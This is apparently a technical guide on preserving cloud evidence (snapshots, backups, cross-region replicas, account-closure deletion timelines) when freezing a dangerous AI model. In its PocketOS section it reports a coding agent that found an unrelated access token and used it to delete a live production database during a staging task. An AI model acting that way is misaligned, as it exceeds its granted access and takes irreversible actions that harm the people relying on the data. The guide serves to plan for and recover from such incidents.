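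On AWS, a machine image depends on separate snapshots. AWS does not let users delete the snapshot of an image's main disk while the image is registered, even if an administrator has disabled the image. This can protect evidence by accident, but only weakly, since someone who can deregister the image can then delete the snapshot. The backup company Druva warns that an image is useless if both it and its snapshots are deleted and only the image can be recovered.

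Many customers leave all this to a managed backup service. The customer writes a plan that sets how often to make backups and how long to keep them, and the service stores the backups in a vault with its own permissions. For example, users can delete a snapshot that AWS Backup made only through the vault, not with the ordinary disk commands, so an engineer who controls the disks but not the vault can't destroy the backups. Google's vaults can also prevent anyone from changing or deleting backups, using the kind of lock described in a later section.

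A team may have backups that it didn't knowingly set up. When someone creates a virtual machine in Google Cloud's web console, Google preselects a backup plan or a snapshot schedule unless the project's settings change that default. Those backups also expire on a schedule. AWS has a similar tool, Data Lifecycle Manager, that creates and deletes snapshots. A freeze has to stop the deletions, preferably without stopping new backups of other systems.

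Shared file systems raise the same issues. Deleting a file system usually deletes the snapshots stored inside it, while a backup in a separate vault usually survives.

### The AWS Recycle Bin

AWS's soft-delete window for disks and snapshots is called the Recycle Bin. It originally covered only snapshots and machine images. *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced support for whole disks, which AWS calls volumes. Nobody can use an item in the Recycle Bin without restoring it first.

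The Recycle Bin keeps only items that match a retention rule when someone deletes them. There are two types of rule:

- A Region-level rule covers every item of one type in a region, such as all snapshots. The owner can exempt items that have particular tags.
- A tag-level rule covers only items with a particular tag, such as "project: model-7".

Owners can set AWS's Recycle Bin to keep deleted disks for 1 to 7 days, and deleted snapshots and machine images for up to a year. If an item matches several retention rules, the longest period applies. The rules also apply to deletions by AWS's own services, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*. So if a backup schedule deletes a snapshot during an investigation, the snapshot may still be in the Recycle Bin.

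An intruder or a dishonest employee could get around this by deleting the rule first and the snapshots second. To prevent that, owners can lock a rule so that nobody, including administrators, can change or delete it. AWS's *Lock a Recycle Bin retention rule to prevent it from being updated* explains that the owner has to choose an "unlock delay" of 7 to 30 days. If somebody unlocks the rule, it stays in force until the delay has passed. Anyone with permission can lock it again during that time, which resets the delay. Only Region-level rules without exempted tags can be locked.

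AWS's *Protect your resources from unintended deletions through Rule Lock for Recycle Bin* uses the example of a rule that keeps deleted snapshots for 10 days and has a 21-day unlock delay. If an intruder takes over the account on 1 June, unlocks the rule and deletes all the snapshots, the intruder can't change the rule until 22 June, but the snapshots still expire on 11 June. The owner has only 10 days to restore them because the 21-day delay protects the rule rather than the snapshots.

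A longer retention period would help more than a longer delay. An administrator can't extend a locked rule's retention period, but can add a second rule with a longer period, which applies to anything deleted afterwards. Deleted whole disks can be kept for at most seven days, so somebody has to notice the deletion within that time. AWS can send an alert when someone unlocks a rule, and its activity logs record who did it, when, and from which IP address.

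### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. PocketOS stored the database on a volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company, and believed for about three days that the recent backups had been deleted too.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. He wrote that the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in "staging", a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume. It searched for an access token (a code that authorises commands), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a delete command. The volume turned out to hold the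 live database. Railway deleted it in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence of the cause, but nobody disputes the command, which Crane and Railway both published.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says he didn't know it could delete volumes. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer more limited tokens, but concedes that its website didn't make the choice obvious.

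The previous August, Railway's *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) had announced a 48-hour grace period for restoring volumes that a person deleted through the dashboard, Railway's website for managing an account. The agent used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, where deletions took effect immediately.

The two accounts differ most on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed both. He quoted Railway's documentation, and Railway's *Backups* does state that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup he could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on the Saturday people arrived to collect cars and PocketOS's customers had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the customers reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.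 More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

Abdelwahab writes that the command caused a "cascading delete", in which deleting the volume also triggered the deletion of items that depended on it. This made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. But Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups, and it recovered the database. Crane confirmed on 27 April that he had the data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Some press coverage, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), describes a permanent loss of three months of data, which turned out to be wrong.

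Both accounts can be largely true, because Crane had lost every recent copy he could see or control, while Railway still had one he didn't know about. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovery used the disaster backups or the hidden volume backups, so the case doesn't show how long either would have lasted.

Eleven days earlier, another customer deleted the wrong volume by hand with the same API command and asked whether Railway had any internal snapshot or backup (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The disaster backups might have saved this database too, or there may have been a technical reason they couldn't. Either way, an investigator who needs deleted data shouldn't treat customer support's first reply as final. It would be better to ask quickly and specifically about the provider's own disaster backups.

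Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

The new delay is short, though. If someone deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff are back at work. It also doesn't apply to "wiping" a volume, which erases the contents but keeps the volume. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had replaced a volume in May got a reply that drew this distinction between deleting and wiping.

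### Backups that disappear with their source

The PocketOS case suggests a question to ask about every backup before a freeze begins: if somebody deletes the source, does the backup go too? The answer varies even within a single provider:

| Copy | What happens when someone deletes the source disk |
|---|---|
| AWS snapshot | It stays |
| Google standard or archive snapshot | It stays |
| Google instant snapshot | Google deletes it too |
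| Azure incremental snapshot | It stays |
| Railway volume backup | Railway deletes it too, after a delay |
| Copy exported to another provider | It stays |

Google's instant snapshots are the easiest to get wrong, because deleting a disk also deletes its instant snapshots. They sit in the same zone or region as the disk and are meant for quick recovery, for example after a failed software update. Suppose an administrator wants to take a dangerous model out of use, sees that the disk has a snapshot from that morning, and deletes the disk. If it was an instant snapshot, the administrator has destroyed the evidence, and Google can't recover deleted snapshots. The remedy, given in Google Cloud's *Create and manage instant snapshots*, is to make a standard snapshot from the instant one before deleting the disk.

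On Railway, the equivalent is to export the database and store the file somewhere else. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that only these exported copies survive the deletion of a volume or project. Restoring an old backup may also be risky. The same guide says this removes any newer backups, while Railway's general page on backups says they remain on the previous volume. Until it is clear which is correct, it is safer not to restore an old backup if the newer ones might be evidence.

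A backup that survives the deletion of its source may still be in the same account. An intruder could then attack both, and the provider could cut off access to both by suspending the account. Google suspended Railway's account by mistake in May 2026, according to daily.dev (2026). At least one copy of the evidence should therefore be in a separate account controlled by different people.

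## Replication to other regions

Replication is a common way to keep a copy in another region or account. The copy might be the only evidence left after somebody wipes the original. People might also keep using it after an administrator has blocked access to the other copies.

### Separate buckets and built-in copies

S3 Replication, Google's cross-bucket replication and Azure's object replication copy objects from one bucket to another under a rule the customer writes. Google's dual-region and multi-region buckets and Azure's geo-redundant storage copy data between regions without such a rule.

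A replication rule creates a second bucket that somebody has to find and block. Built-in replication usually avoids this extra step because one set of permissions covers both regions.

| | Can people read the second copy separately? | Can it have its own permissions and locks? |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Replication | Yes | Yes |
| Google cross-bucket replication | Yes | Yes |
| Azure object replication | Yes | Yes |
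| Google dual-region or multi-region bucket | No, both regions share one bucket | No |
| Azure geo-redundant storage | Only after a switch to the second region | No |
| Azure geo-redundant storage with read access | Yes, at the "-secondary" address | No, the same keys open both |

According to Microsoft, nobody can write to the destination container while Azure's object replication is running. People with permission can still read and delete the data in it, so the replica is not fully frozen.

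The two buckets may belong to different accounts. On S3, the customer can make the destination account the owner of the replicas, which AWS describes as a way to restrict access to them. This helps if an intruder takes over the source account, but the team that trained a model may then be unable to block the replica. Azure accounts created since 15 December 2023 don't allow replication to another organisation by default, though older accounts may.

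### One upload, from source to replica

Replication between regions is asynchronous, which means that the service confirms an upload before the second region has a copy. The delay is called replication lag. AWS's *Getting replication status information* describes the labels that S3 gives an object along the way:

1. A program uploads a file to the source bucket. S3 stores it there and marks it PENDING.
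2. S3 copies the file to the destination in the background, using permissions that the customer granted when setting up the rule.
3. When the copy is complete, the original's status changes to COMPLETED. The copy has the status REPLICA.
4. If S3 lacks a permission it needs, the original's status becomes FAILED and S3 doesn't try again. If the destination region is merely offline, the status stays PENDING and S3 resumes later.

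An object with a FAILED replication status may still have replicas. AWS's *Detect stalled Amazon S3 live replication to prevent unexpected storage costs* explains that if a bucket replicates to several destinations and one fails, S3 marks the object FAILED even though the others have full copies. The same happens if the data arrives but its tags or lock settings don't. Anyone freezing a dataset or checkpoint should therefore check the destination buckets directly.

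Files can also arrive out of order. S3 copies many objects in parallel, and someone replying to aj_park on AWS's question site advises assuming that the order will differ. Large checkpoints are often split into many files, so a replica might have file 80 before file 3. Someone who sees a destination folder full of checkpoint files could easily assume the set is complete.

### How long replication takes

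The providers publish these times:

| Service | Published time |
|---|---|
| S3, standard | Most objects within 15 minutes, sometimes up to 48 hours |
| S3 with Replication Time Control | 99.9% of objects within 15 minutes |
| Google dual-region or multi-region, default | Target of 99.9% of objects within 1 hour and all within 12 hours |
| Google dual-region with turbo replication | Target of all objects within 15 minutes |
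| Google cross-bucket replication | No target, commonly minutes to tens of minutes |
| Azure object replication, standard | No guaranteed time |
| Azure object replication with priority | 99.0% of objects within 15 minutes, on the same continent |
| Azure geo-redundant storage, standard | Typically under 15 minutes, with no commitment |
| Azure geo-redundant storage with priority | No more than 15 minutes behind for 99.0% of the month |

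The 48-hour figure comes from AWS's *Why is it taking a long time to replicate Amazon S3 objects*, which lists several causes of delay: the distance between regions, the size and number of objects, and limits on encryption requests. Google Cloud's estimate for cross-bucket replication assumes fewer than 3,000 changes per second and objects smaller than 1 GiB, but many checkpoint files are larger.

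The 15-minute commitments are less useful in an emergency than they sound. S3's is a paid option, and under the *Amazon S3 Replication Time Control Feature Service Level Agreement*, AWS measures its performance over a month for each pair of regions. If AWS misses the target, the customer's only remedy is a credit against future charges. Even if AWS meets the 99.9% target, a million objects in a billion-object dataset could arrive late.

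Azure's commitments have exclusions that matter especially for AI models. Microsoft's *Priority replication for Azure Storage object replication* excludes objects larger than 5 GB, periods when data is moving faster than 1 gigabit per second, and the backlog that follows those periods. Microsoft's *Azure Storage Geo Priority Replication* also excludes periods above that speed. Its 99.0% commitment allows the second region to be more than 15 minutes behind for about seven hours in a 30-day month.

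In practice, small files often arrive much sooner. *A Chunked-Object Pattern for Multi-Region Large Payload Storage in Managed NoSQL Databases* (2025) describes tests on a financial system that handled about 55 transactions per second, with files of 400 KB to 2 MB. S3's copies frequently lagged by 15 to 30 seconds, while the matching database records arrived in under two. (The paper also states that no major provider offers a guaranteed replication time for object storage, which is wrong, since AWS's agreement dates from at least 2022.)

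*Serverless Replication of Object Storage across Multi-Vendor Clouds and Regions* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that copies data between different cloud providers. On records of real workloads, it kept the delay under 10 seconds for 99.99% of replications. A customer that uses its own replication tool could therefore have a new checkpoint in another company's cloud before anyone notices a problem.

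Measuring the lag is better than relying on published times. S3 can report how many bytes and operations are waiting and how many seconds the destination is behind. These measurements are off by default unless the customer pays for the 15-minute option, and they can take about 15 minutes to appear after the customer turns it on. Azure's object replication can sort its waiting data by age, from under five minutes to over 24 hours. For geo-redundant storage, Microsoft provides a "Last Sync Time", which helps show how far the second region is behind the first.

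### How much data has not yet arrived

While a program uploads steadily, the amount of data missing from the replica is roughly the write rate multiplied by the lag. At 2.5 GB per second with a 60-second lag, about 150 GB exists only at the source.

Suppose a training run saves an 840 GB checkpoint to S3 at 2.5 GB per second, as 84 files of 10 GB each. The upload takes 336 seconds. If the replica lags by 60 seconds, it is still missing about 15 of the files when the upload ends. If it lags by 336 seconds or more, it may be missing all of them. With a 15-minute lag, up to 2,250 GB could be waiting to replicate, about 2.7 times the size of the checkpoint.

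S3's 15-minute commitment wouldn't cover this upload, which runs at 2.5 GB (20 gigabits) per second. AWS's *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control* says that the commitment lapses while replication exceeds a default quota of 1 gigabit per second, though customers can ask for a higher quota. At 1 gigabit per second, the checkpoint would take 112 minutes to replicate, and only 42 of its 840 GB would have arrived when the upload ended. The real time might be much shorter, because AWS doesn't say that it slows replication down to the quota.

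Even a slower upload that qualified could leave the replica incomplete. If each of the 84 files had an independent 99.9% chance of arriving within 15 minutes, the chance of all of them arriving in time would be 0.999^84, or about 92%. About one checkpoint in twelve would be missing at least one file after 15 minutes. If delays come in clusters, as they probably do, fewer checkpoints would be incomplete, but each of those would be missing more files.

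### What S3 copies and what it leaves behind

By default, S3 copies each new object along with its metadata, tags and any retention lock. It also copies later changes to the object's access list, unless the replicas belong to the destination account. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* lists many exceptions, and the following are the most likely to affect a freeze:

- **Objects older than the rule.** If a team turned on replication in June, May's checkpoints have no replica unless somebody ran a separate job called Batch Replication.
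- **Replicas of replicas.** If bucket A replicates to B and B replicates to C, files that came from A stop at B. C receives only files that people uploaded directly to B.
- **Objects already sent elsewhere.** If the team changes a rule's destination, S3 doesn't send the old files again. Their only replicas may be in a bucket that the team no longer uses.
- **Archived objects.** S3 can't replicate objects in its slowest archive classes until somebody restores them and copies them to another class.
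- **Objects tagged too late.** A rule can select files by tag, but live replication misses a file if the program adds the tag after the upload.
- **Lifecycle actions and bucket settings.** The destination keeps its own expiry rules, and changes to the source bucket's settings don't reach it.

Google's cross-bucket replication and Azure's object replication also skip existing objects by default, although Azure has an option to include them. Azure doesn't replicate snapshots, and replication fails if someone moves an object to the archive tier at the source or destination.

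The services also differ in how easily an investigator can match a replica to its original. S3 keeps the version ID, so a version has the same ID in both buckets. Azure gives the copy a new version ID. Google's cross-bucket replication doesn't preserve the object's creation and last-updated dates, so a replicated checkpoint could look newer than it is. On Google and Azure, investigators will need a saved listing of the source bucket to show which original a replica came from.

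### Deletions at the source

S3 usually does not replicate deletions. If someone deletes a file without naming a version, S3 adds a delete marker to the source bucket only. The owner can choose to replicate these markers, which makes the file look deleted in both buckets, although its versions remain in both. Some older replication rules copy markers even if no one chose that option, so an administrator should check the rules before assuming that the file is still visible in the replica.

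AWS's *Replicating delete markers between buckets* adds that the 15-minute commitment doesn't cover delete markers, and that S3 never replicates markers created by lifecycle rules. A file that expired at the source may therefore still be in ordinary use at the destination.

If someone permanently deletes a particular version from the source bucket, S3 leaves the replica in place. AWS says this protects data from malicious deletions. In the earlier example, Monday's checkpoint was version 111111 of model.bin. If that bucket had a replica and an intruder deleted that version at the source, an investigator could still download it from the destination bucket by its ID. The intruder would need permission to delete from both buckets to destroy both copies.

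Other services handle deletions differently:

| Deletion at the source | S3 replica | Google cross-bucket replica | Azure object replica | Built-in second region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, naming no version | Unchanged by default | Unchanged | Current version becomes a previous version | Deletion applies there too |
| Delete, naming an old version | Unchanged | Unchanged | Deletion may carry over | Deletion applies there too |

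Microsoft says that Azure replicates any write or delete, so it would be risky to rely on an Azure replica for protection against someone who can delete old versions. A retention lock or legal hold on the destination helps, because it stops Azure from applying the deletion there even if the deletion succeeded at the source.

Azure's built-in geo-redundant storage typically takes less than 15 minutes to copy changes to the second region. If the account has read access to that region, investigators who act almost immediately might still find a just-deleted file at the "-secondary" address.

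### A usable copy under different rules

A replica is separate from its source, so it survives if the source is deleted, but it also stays accessible if somebody blocks the source. Suppose a company replicates its checkpoints to a second region so that engineers there can load them faster. After an incident, an administrator blocks the first bucket and confirms that nobody can download from it. The engineers in the second region can still load the model.

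The replica may also expire on a different date. If the source bucket keeps files for a year and the destination keeps them for 30 days, stopping the source's lifecycle rule does not prevent the replica from expiring. S3 counts the replica's age from the creation of the original, according to AWS's *Requirements and considerations for replication*. An administrator trying to preserve a 40-day-old checkpoint could therefore replicate it to a bucket where a 30-day expiration rule applies to it immediately. The destination's rules need checking before replication.

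Locks are an exception, because S3 copies them. A replica keeps the original's retention lock, or gets the destination's default if the original has none. Another reply to aj_park says that S3 also copies locks and legal holds added after replication, as well as later changes to a hold. If that is right, removing a hold at the source could also remove it from the replica. The same reply says that S3 won't replicate locked objects at all if its replication role lacks permission to read locks and holds. Whoever places a hold should check it in both buckets, and again after any change.

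According to AWS, customers can also set up two-way replication and have S3 copy changes to a replica's tags or locks back to the original. If an administrator then secures only one bucket, people with access to the other can still change the metadata in both.

### Pausing replication or letting it finish

When a freeze begins, some files may be in transit to another region. Stopping replication prevents new copies, but it can also leave an incomplete checkpoint at the destination and lose the chance of a full copy outside the source account.

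AWS's *Managing or pausing live replication* describes three ways to interrupt replication on S3:

| Method | Effect on files not yet copied | How copying restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the replication rule | S3 skips files that arrive while the rule is off | Someone runs Batch Replication |
| Use the temporary pause in AWS's fault-testing service | Existing files may keep copying for up to an hour | Automatically, when the pause ends |
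| Remove S3's permissions | S3 marks the files FAILED | Someone restores permissions and runs Batch Replication |

The temporary pause is poorly suited to a freeze. According to AWS, it can select buckets only by tag and lasts from one minute to 12 hours. Replication then resumes automatically. The hour during which copying may continue could also be long enough to copy a whole checkpoint. If replication keeps up with the 2.5 GB per second upload, all 840 GB could cross in under six minutes. Even at 1 gigabit per second, another 450 GB could arrive in that hour.

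AWS recommends disabling the replication rule to stop replication, and advises against removing permissions because this makes replication fail. An administrator might cause this failure by accident, because a policy that denies everyone access to a bucket can also block the replication role.

Since April 2026, S3 lifecycle rules no longer expire files that failed to replicate, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Lifecycle pauses actions on objects that are unable to replicate* (2026). S3 already protected files that were waiting to replicate. A file that failed now stays at the source until someone fixes the problem or deletes the file by hand. AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* explains that once replication succeeds, S3 applies the lifecycle rules again, and a file past its expiry date becomes eligible for removal. An administrator should therefore disable the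 expiry rules at the source before letting a backlog finish replicating.

Whether to let replication finish depends mostly on who controls the destination. If the same organisation controls both the source and the destination, and can block access to the destination, it is usually better to let replication finish because this produces a complete second copy. The administrator can let only the investigators and the replication role access the destination. A second copy is especially valuable if an intruder may still have access to the source.

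If the destination belongs to a partner, or nobody can block it quickly, it is safer to disable the rule and preserve the source. The partner may already have some or all of the files, so someone still has to ask it to keep them intact and stop using them. In either case, the destination needs attention first, because copying may continue after the administrator tries to stop it.

To stop object replication on Azure, an administrator has to delete the rule or the whole policy, which makes the destination container writable again. The administrator should therefore lock the destination or remove people's write permissions first. Built-in replication on Google and Azure doesn't require this step, because the copy in the second region has no separate permissions to secure.

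After replication finishes or stops, the team has to establish what reached the destination. S3 can produce an inventory listing the replication status of every object in the source bucket, which the team can compare with a list of versions in the destination. S3 access logs, if they were on, record each replicated object and each lifecycle deletion. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, omits lifecycle deletions. AWS doesn't guarantee that the access logs are complete, so a missing entry doesn't prove that an object was never copied.

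## What happens to stored data when an account is suspended, closed or deleted

A replica in another region or a backup in a separate vault often belongs to the same account as the original. If somebody closes that account, all of these copies become hard to reach at once, and the provider eventually deletes them.

This can happen in four ways. The provider can suspend an account, which temporarily stops the customer from using it, for example because of an unpaid bill or suspected abuse. The customer can close the account. The provider can terminate the contract. On Google Cloud and Azure, the customer can also delete a single project or subscription along with everything in it. (On AWS, closing the account has much the same effect.)

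Suspending, closing or deleting an account starts a countdown to permanent deletion of its data, and can lock out the people who would need to stop the deletion. This makes all three risky ways to freeze a dangerous model, even though most of them stop people from using it.

| Event | Time before deletion | Can the customer read the data? | Can the customer get the account back? | Can the customer delete the data? |
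|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS suspends an account | 30 days, then AWS closes the account | No | Yes, by paying or resolving the problem | No |
| Customer closes an AWS account | 90 days | Only after reopening it | Yes | Only after reopening it |
| AWS terminates the contract for convenience | At least 30 days after termination | Yes, if the customer has paid | Not stated | Not stated |
| AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request | None promised | Not promised | Not stated | Not stated |
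| Google suspends a project | 9 months, then Google marks it for deletion | No | Yes, by appeal | Not stated |
| Customer deletes a Google project | 30 days, but 7 or fewer for some buckets | Only after restoring it | Yes | Only after restoring it |
| Google contract ends | Recovery period of up to 30 days | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Azure disables a subscription | 1 to 90 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
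| Customer cancels an Azure subscription | 30 to 90 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### AWS: 90 days after closure

A customer who closes an AWS account can reopen it during a 90-day "post-closure period". To do so, the customer must contact AWS Support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. After 90 days, AWS deletes the account's content, including backups under a retention lock (see the next section).

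Closing an account also cuts off other accounts that had permission to use its data. An investigator working from a shared snapshot would lose access to it. The closure can take several hours to take effect in every region and service, so some people might still be able to download a checkpoint until then.

Large customers group their accounts into an "organization", and its management account can close the others. AWS limits this to 10% of the accounts in any 30 days, but always allows at least ten closures. An intruder who took over the management account of a company with 50 accounts could therefore close ten of them in a month. A backup account in the same organization could be one of the ten, so somebody planning for this risk should keep one copy outside the organization.

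Activity logs can also be lost when an account closes. A CloudTrail "trail", which delivers log entries to a bucket, continues to exist after the closure, but if the bucket is in the closed account, AWS deletes it along with everything else. Closing the account doesn't delete logs delivered to a bucket in another account.

Suspension has a shorter deadline, because AWS closes the account if the customer doesn't get it reinstated within 30 days. In the meantime, the customer can't delete anything, and AWS Support can't do it for them. An older answer on AWS's question site, David C's *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, adds that all requests to AWS's services fail, but that AWS doesn't immediately delete the data or terminate running machines. If that is still true, suspending an account doesn't guarantee that a model already running in it will stop.

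AWS's own guidance conflicts on how soon a closed account becomes permanently closed. Its article on suspended accounts, which AWS updated in 2026, gives 60 days, while its main guide and its article on reopening accounts give 90. If AWS suspended an account on 1 June and closed it on 1 July, the data could disappear on 30 August or on 29 September. The main guide is probably the better authority, but it would be unwise to rely on it and leave the evidence in the account through September.

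Termination by AWS is the least predictable case. Under the June 2026 version of its customer agreement, AWS can end the contract for any reason with at least 30 days' notice. For 30 days after termination, AWS promises not to remove the customer's content because of the termination, and to let a customer who has paid retrieve it.

That promise doesn't apply if AWS terminates for cause, or to comply with the law or a government request. AWS can terminate for cause immediately if the problem behind a suspension can't be fixed, and grounds for suspension include a security risk to other people. A company whose AI model had attacked outside systems might well fall under these terms, and would then have no contractual right to any grace period. AWS might keep the data anyway, but an investigator would need to ask for that explicitly and quickly.

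### Google Cloud: 30 days for a project, but perhaps 7 for its buckets

When a customer deletes a Google Cloud project, everything in it becomes unusable immediately. Its owners can restore the project within 30 days, but Google may delete its Cloud Storage data after seven, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*. Someone who restores a project on day 10 could therefore recover its virtual disks but not its Cloud Storage buckets.

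Under Google's older guidance, described earlier, soft delete couldn't recover anything in a deleted project. According to the current version of the page, Google Cloud keeps a bucket with soft delete for its soft-delete period or the project's recovery window, whichever is shorter. A bucket with the default setting therefore lasts 7 days, and one with a 90-day setting lasts 30, the length of the project's window. Google may immediately delete a bucket that doesn't have soft delete, so owners who turned the feature off to save money are most at risk of losing data if somebody deletes the project.

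After a project is restored, some services take up to 36 hours to work fully, and someone has to reconnect the billing account by hand.

Google keeps suspended projects much longer. It shuts down the project's workloads, blocks access to it and emails the owners about how to appeal. After nine months, Google Cloud marks the project for deletion, which takes about 30 more days, though Google deletes Cloud Storage data much sooner. Investigators who started seven months after an incident, as in the case of Claude Opus 4.6, could still find the files in a suspended Google project, but the files would probably be gone from an AWS account that nobody had reinstated.

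Google normally warns customers before suspending them, but it may act without warning in a security emergency, according to its answers to common questions about policy violations. If Google suspends a billing account instead of a project, it suspends everything attached to that account, although machines may keep running for a short time, according to Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*. If the billing account stays invalid for a long time, Google may permanently remove some resources.

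Staff departures can also destroy a project. Suppose a small company trains its model in a project that doesn't belong to a Google "organization", and the only owner is an engineer. After an incident, the company deletes the engineer's Google account to cut off their access to the model. Google then deletes the project, perhaps after a recovery period of up to 30 days. Suspending the account instead would avoid this, because Google doesn't treat a project as ownerless when its owners are suspended. Moving the project into an organization beforehand would be better still.

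Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* sets a recovery period of up to 30 days for a customer's data after their contract ends. Google must then delete the data within 180 days, unless the law requires Google to keep it. The addendum counts a suspension as part of the contract's term, so suspending a customer doesn't by itself trigger this deletion.

### Azure: readable, and easy to delete

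When an Azure subscription is disabled, virtual machines stop and storage becomes read-only, according to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*. Customers can't create or update resources, but they can still retrieve or delete them. Most of the reasons Microsoft lists for disabling a subscription involve payment, such as an overdue bill or an exhausted spending limit.

This is close to the worst combination for a freeze. If storage is read-only in the ordinary sense, people with access can still download the checkpoint and run it elsewhere. They may not be able to delete individual files, but Microsoft's rules suggest that an administrator could delete the whole storage account, because that is a control-plane command.

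The deadline is also vague. Microsoft says a subscription may stay disabled for 1 to 90 days, depending on its type, before it is permanently deleted. For cancelled subscriptions, Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* gives 30 to 90 days. On a more general page, Microsoft promises to keep data for 90 days after a subscription expires or the customer ends it, and then to delete the data, including backups, within another 90 days. That promise excludes free trials and doesn't mention subscriptions that Microsoft terminates. Unless Microsoft confirms a longer period, it would be safest to assume 30 days for a cancelled subscription and to act on the first day for a disabled one.

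The customer can also end the wait early. According to the newer edition of Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* for Azure's Chinese service, the owner can delete a subscription three days after cancelling it, or seven days if it came through a partner or Microsoft's sales staff. The owner must first delete the resources inside, and Azure may block the deletion of files under a retention lock.

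A subscriber can ask Microsoft Support for expedited removal. Microsoft then deletes all the user data three days after an administrator enters a code that Microsoft supplies. A dishonest administrator could use this to destroy evidence well before the standard period ends, so whoever is running the freeze should ask Microsoft whether such a request is pending.

### Whether the deletion clocks keep running

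When a provider suspends an account, a lifecycle rule may already be due to delete a checkpoint. The main documents on suspension and closure (AWS's guide to closing accounts, Google's suspension guidelines and Microsoft's list of subscription states) don't mention lifecycle rules, so they don't explain whether the rule will still run.

The contracts give customers little protection from their own deletion rules. AWS promises not to remove content "as a result of the termination" for 30 days after an account is terminated. If a rule the customer wrote earlier deletes a checkpoint in that period, AWS could reasonably say that the termination didn't cause the deletion. Under Google's addendum, a customer who uses the service to delete data and can't recover it has instructed Google to delete that data. The addendum doesn't specify whether this includes deletion by a rule that the customer wrote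 before a suspension and can no longer switch off.

According to Google, if a bucket is already in soft delete when somebody deletes its project, the soft-delete period keeps running. For example, a bucket that enters soft delete on 1 June with a seven-day period expires on 8 June, even if somebody deletes the project on 4 June. Restoring the project on 12 June won't bring the bucket back. Google doesn't say whether the period also keeps running in a suspended project, and AWS and Microsoft don't mention soft-delete periods in their documents on closing or disabling an account.

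It seems best to assume that every deletion timer keeps running while an account is suspended. S3's lifecycle rules continue when a bucket's policy denies access to everyone, so there is no strong reason to expect them to stop when an account is suspended. Wrongly assuming that the timers have stopped could lead to the loss of evidence, whereas wrongly assuming that they are still running only creates some unnecessary work.

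The customer may be unable to stop lifecycle rules after the suspension begins. On AWS and Google, the customer loses access to the settings. On Azure, updates are disabled, so an administrator can't edit a lifecycle rule but might still be able to delete it. A company that intends to close an account should first disable its lifecycle rules and copy the evidence to another account. If the provider has already suspended the account, the company should ask in writing whether the rules are still running and whether the provider can stop them.

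A company that wants to freeze its own model would usually do better to keep the account open and paid for, and remove people's permissions instead.

### Google's deletion pipeline

When the last grace period ends, the data doesn't vanish from every disk at once. Google has published an unusually detailed description of what happens next, with the caveat that it was accurate as of May 2024. Google Cloud describes four stages:

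1. Someone requests deletion of an object, a project or a whole account. Google can also issue the request itself, for instance when its relationship with the customer ends.
2. Google marks the data for deletion, usually at once and with a target of 24 hours. An internal recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, depending on the service and the type of request.
3. Google removes the data from its active systems, the ones that serve customers. This generally takes about two months from the request.
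4. The data expires from Google's backup systems, within six months (180 days) of the request.

In the second stage for a project, Google sends the project's number to every service that holds anything belonging to it, and each service suspends its part. When the recovery period ends, Google sends a second signal to begin the deletion, repeating it if necessary until every service has acknowledged it.

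The third stage is slow because most services mark the space held by deleted data as available and overwrite it later. Bigtable, one of Google's databases, keeps its data in very large tables, and rewriting a table after every deletion would take a lot of computing power. Google rewrites the tables at regular intervals instead, and two months is usually enough for two major rounds.

If somebody deleted a project on 1 June, Google would aim to mark it for deletion by 2 June. The recovery period could last until 1 July. The data would generally leave the active systems by about the start of August, and the last backups containing it would expire by 28 November.

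However, 28 November is only Google's deadline for finishing the deletion, and Google doesn't promise to keep anything until then. The earlier stages can also happen much sooner than the dates given, because Google may start removing data from active systems as soon as it receives the request.

The internal backups are also a poor source for recovering one customer's files. Google makes them on daily, weekly and monthly cycles, and a deleted checkpoint might be in a snapshot that also contains many other customers' data. Recovering it could require restoring a whole storage system, and Google describes no way for customers to request this.

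Even if Google agreed to try, it might already have destroyed the file's encryption key. Google uses this method of deletion, called cryptographic erasure, in Cloud Storage. A key is tiny compared with a checkpoint, so Google can destroy it without first overwriting hundreds of gigabytes in several places. Google doesn't publish a minimum retention time for the key.

The PocketOS case suggests that it is still worth asking the provider to recover deleted data. A request to Google should give the exact bucket, file name and generation number. But recovery is probably less likely at Google than at a small host, and a plan for preserving evidence shouldn't depend on it.

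### The Railway suspension of May 2026

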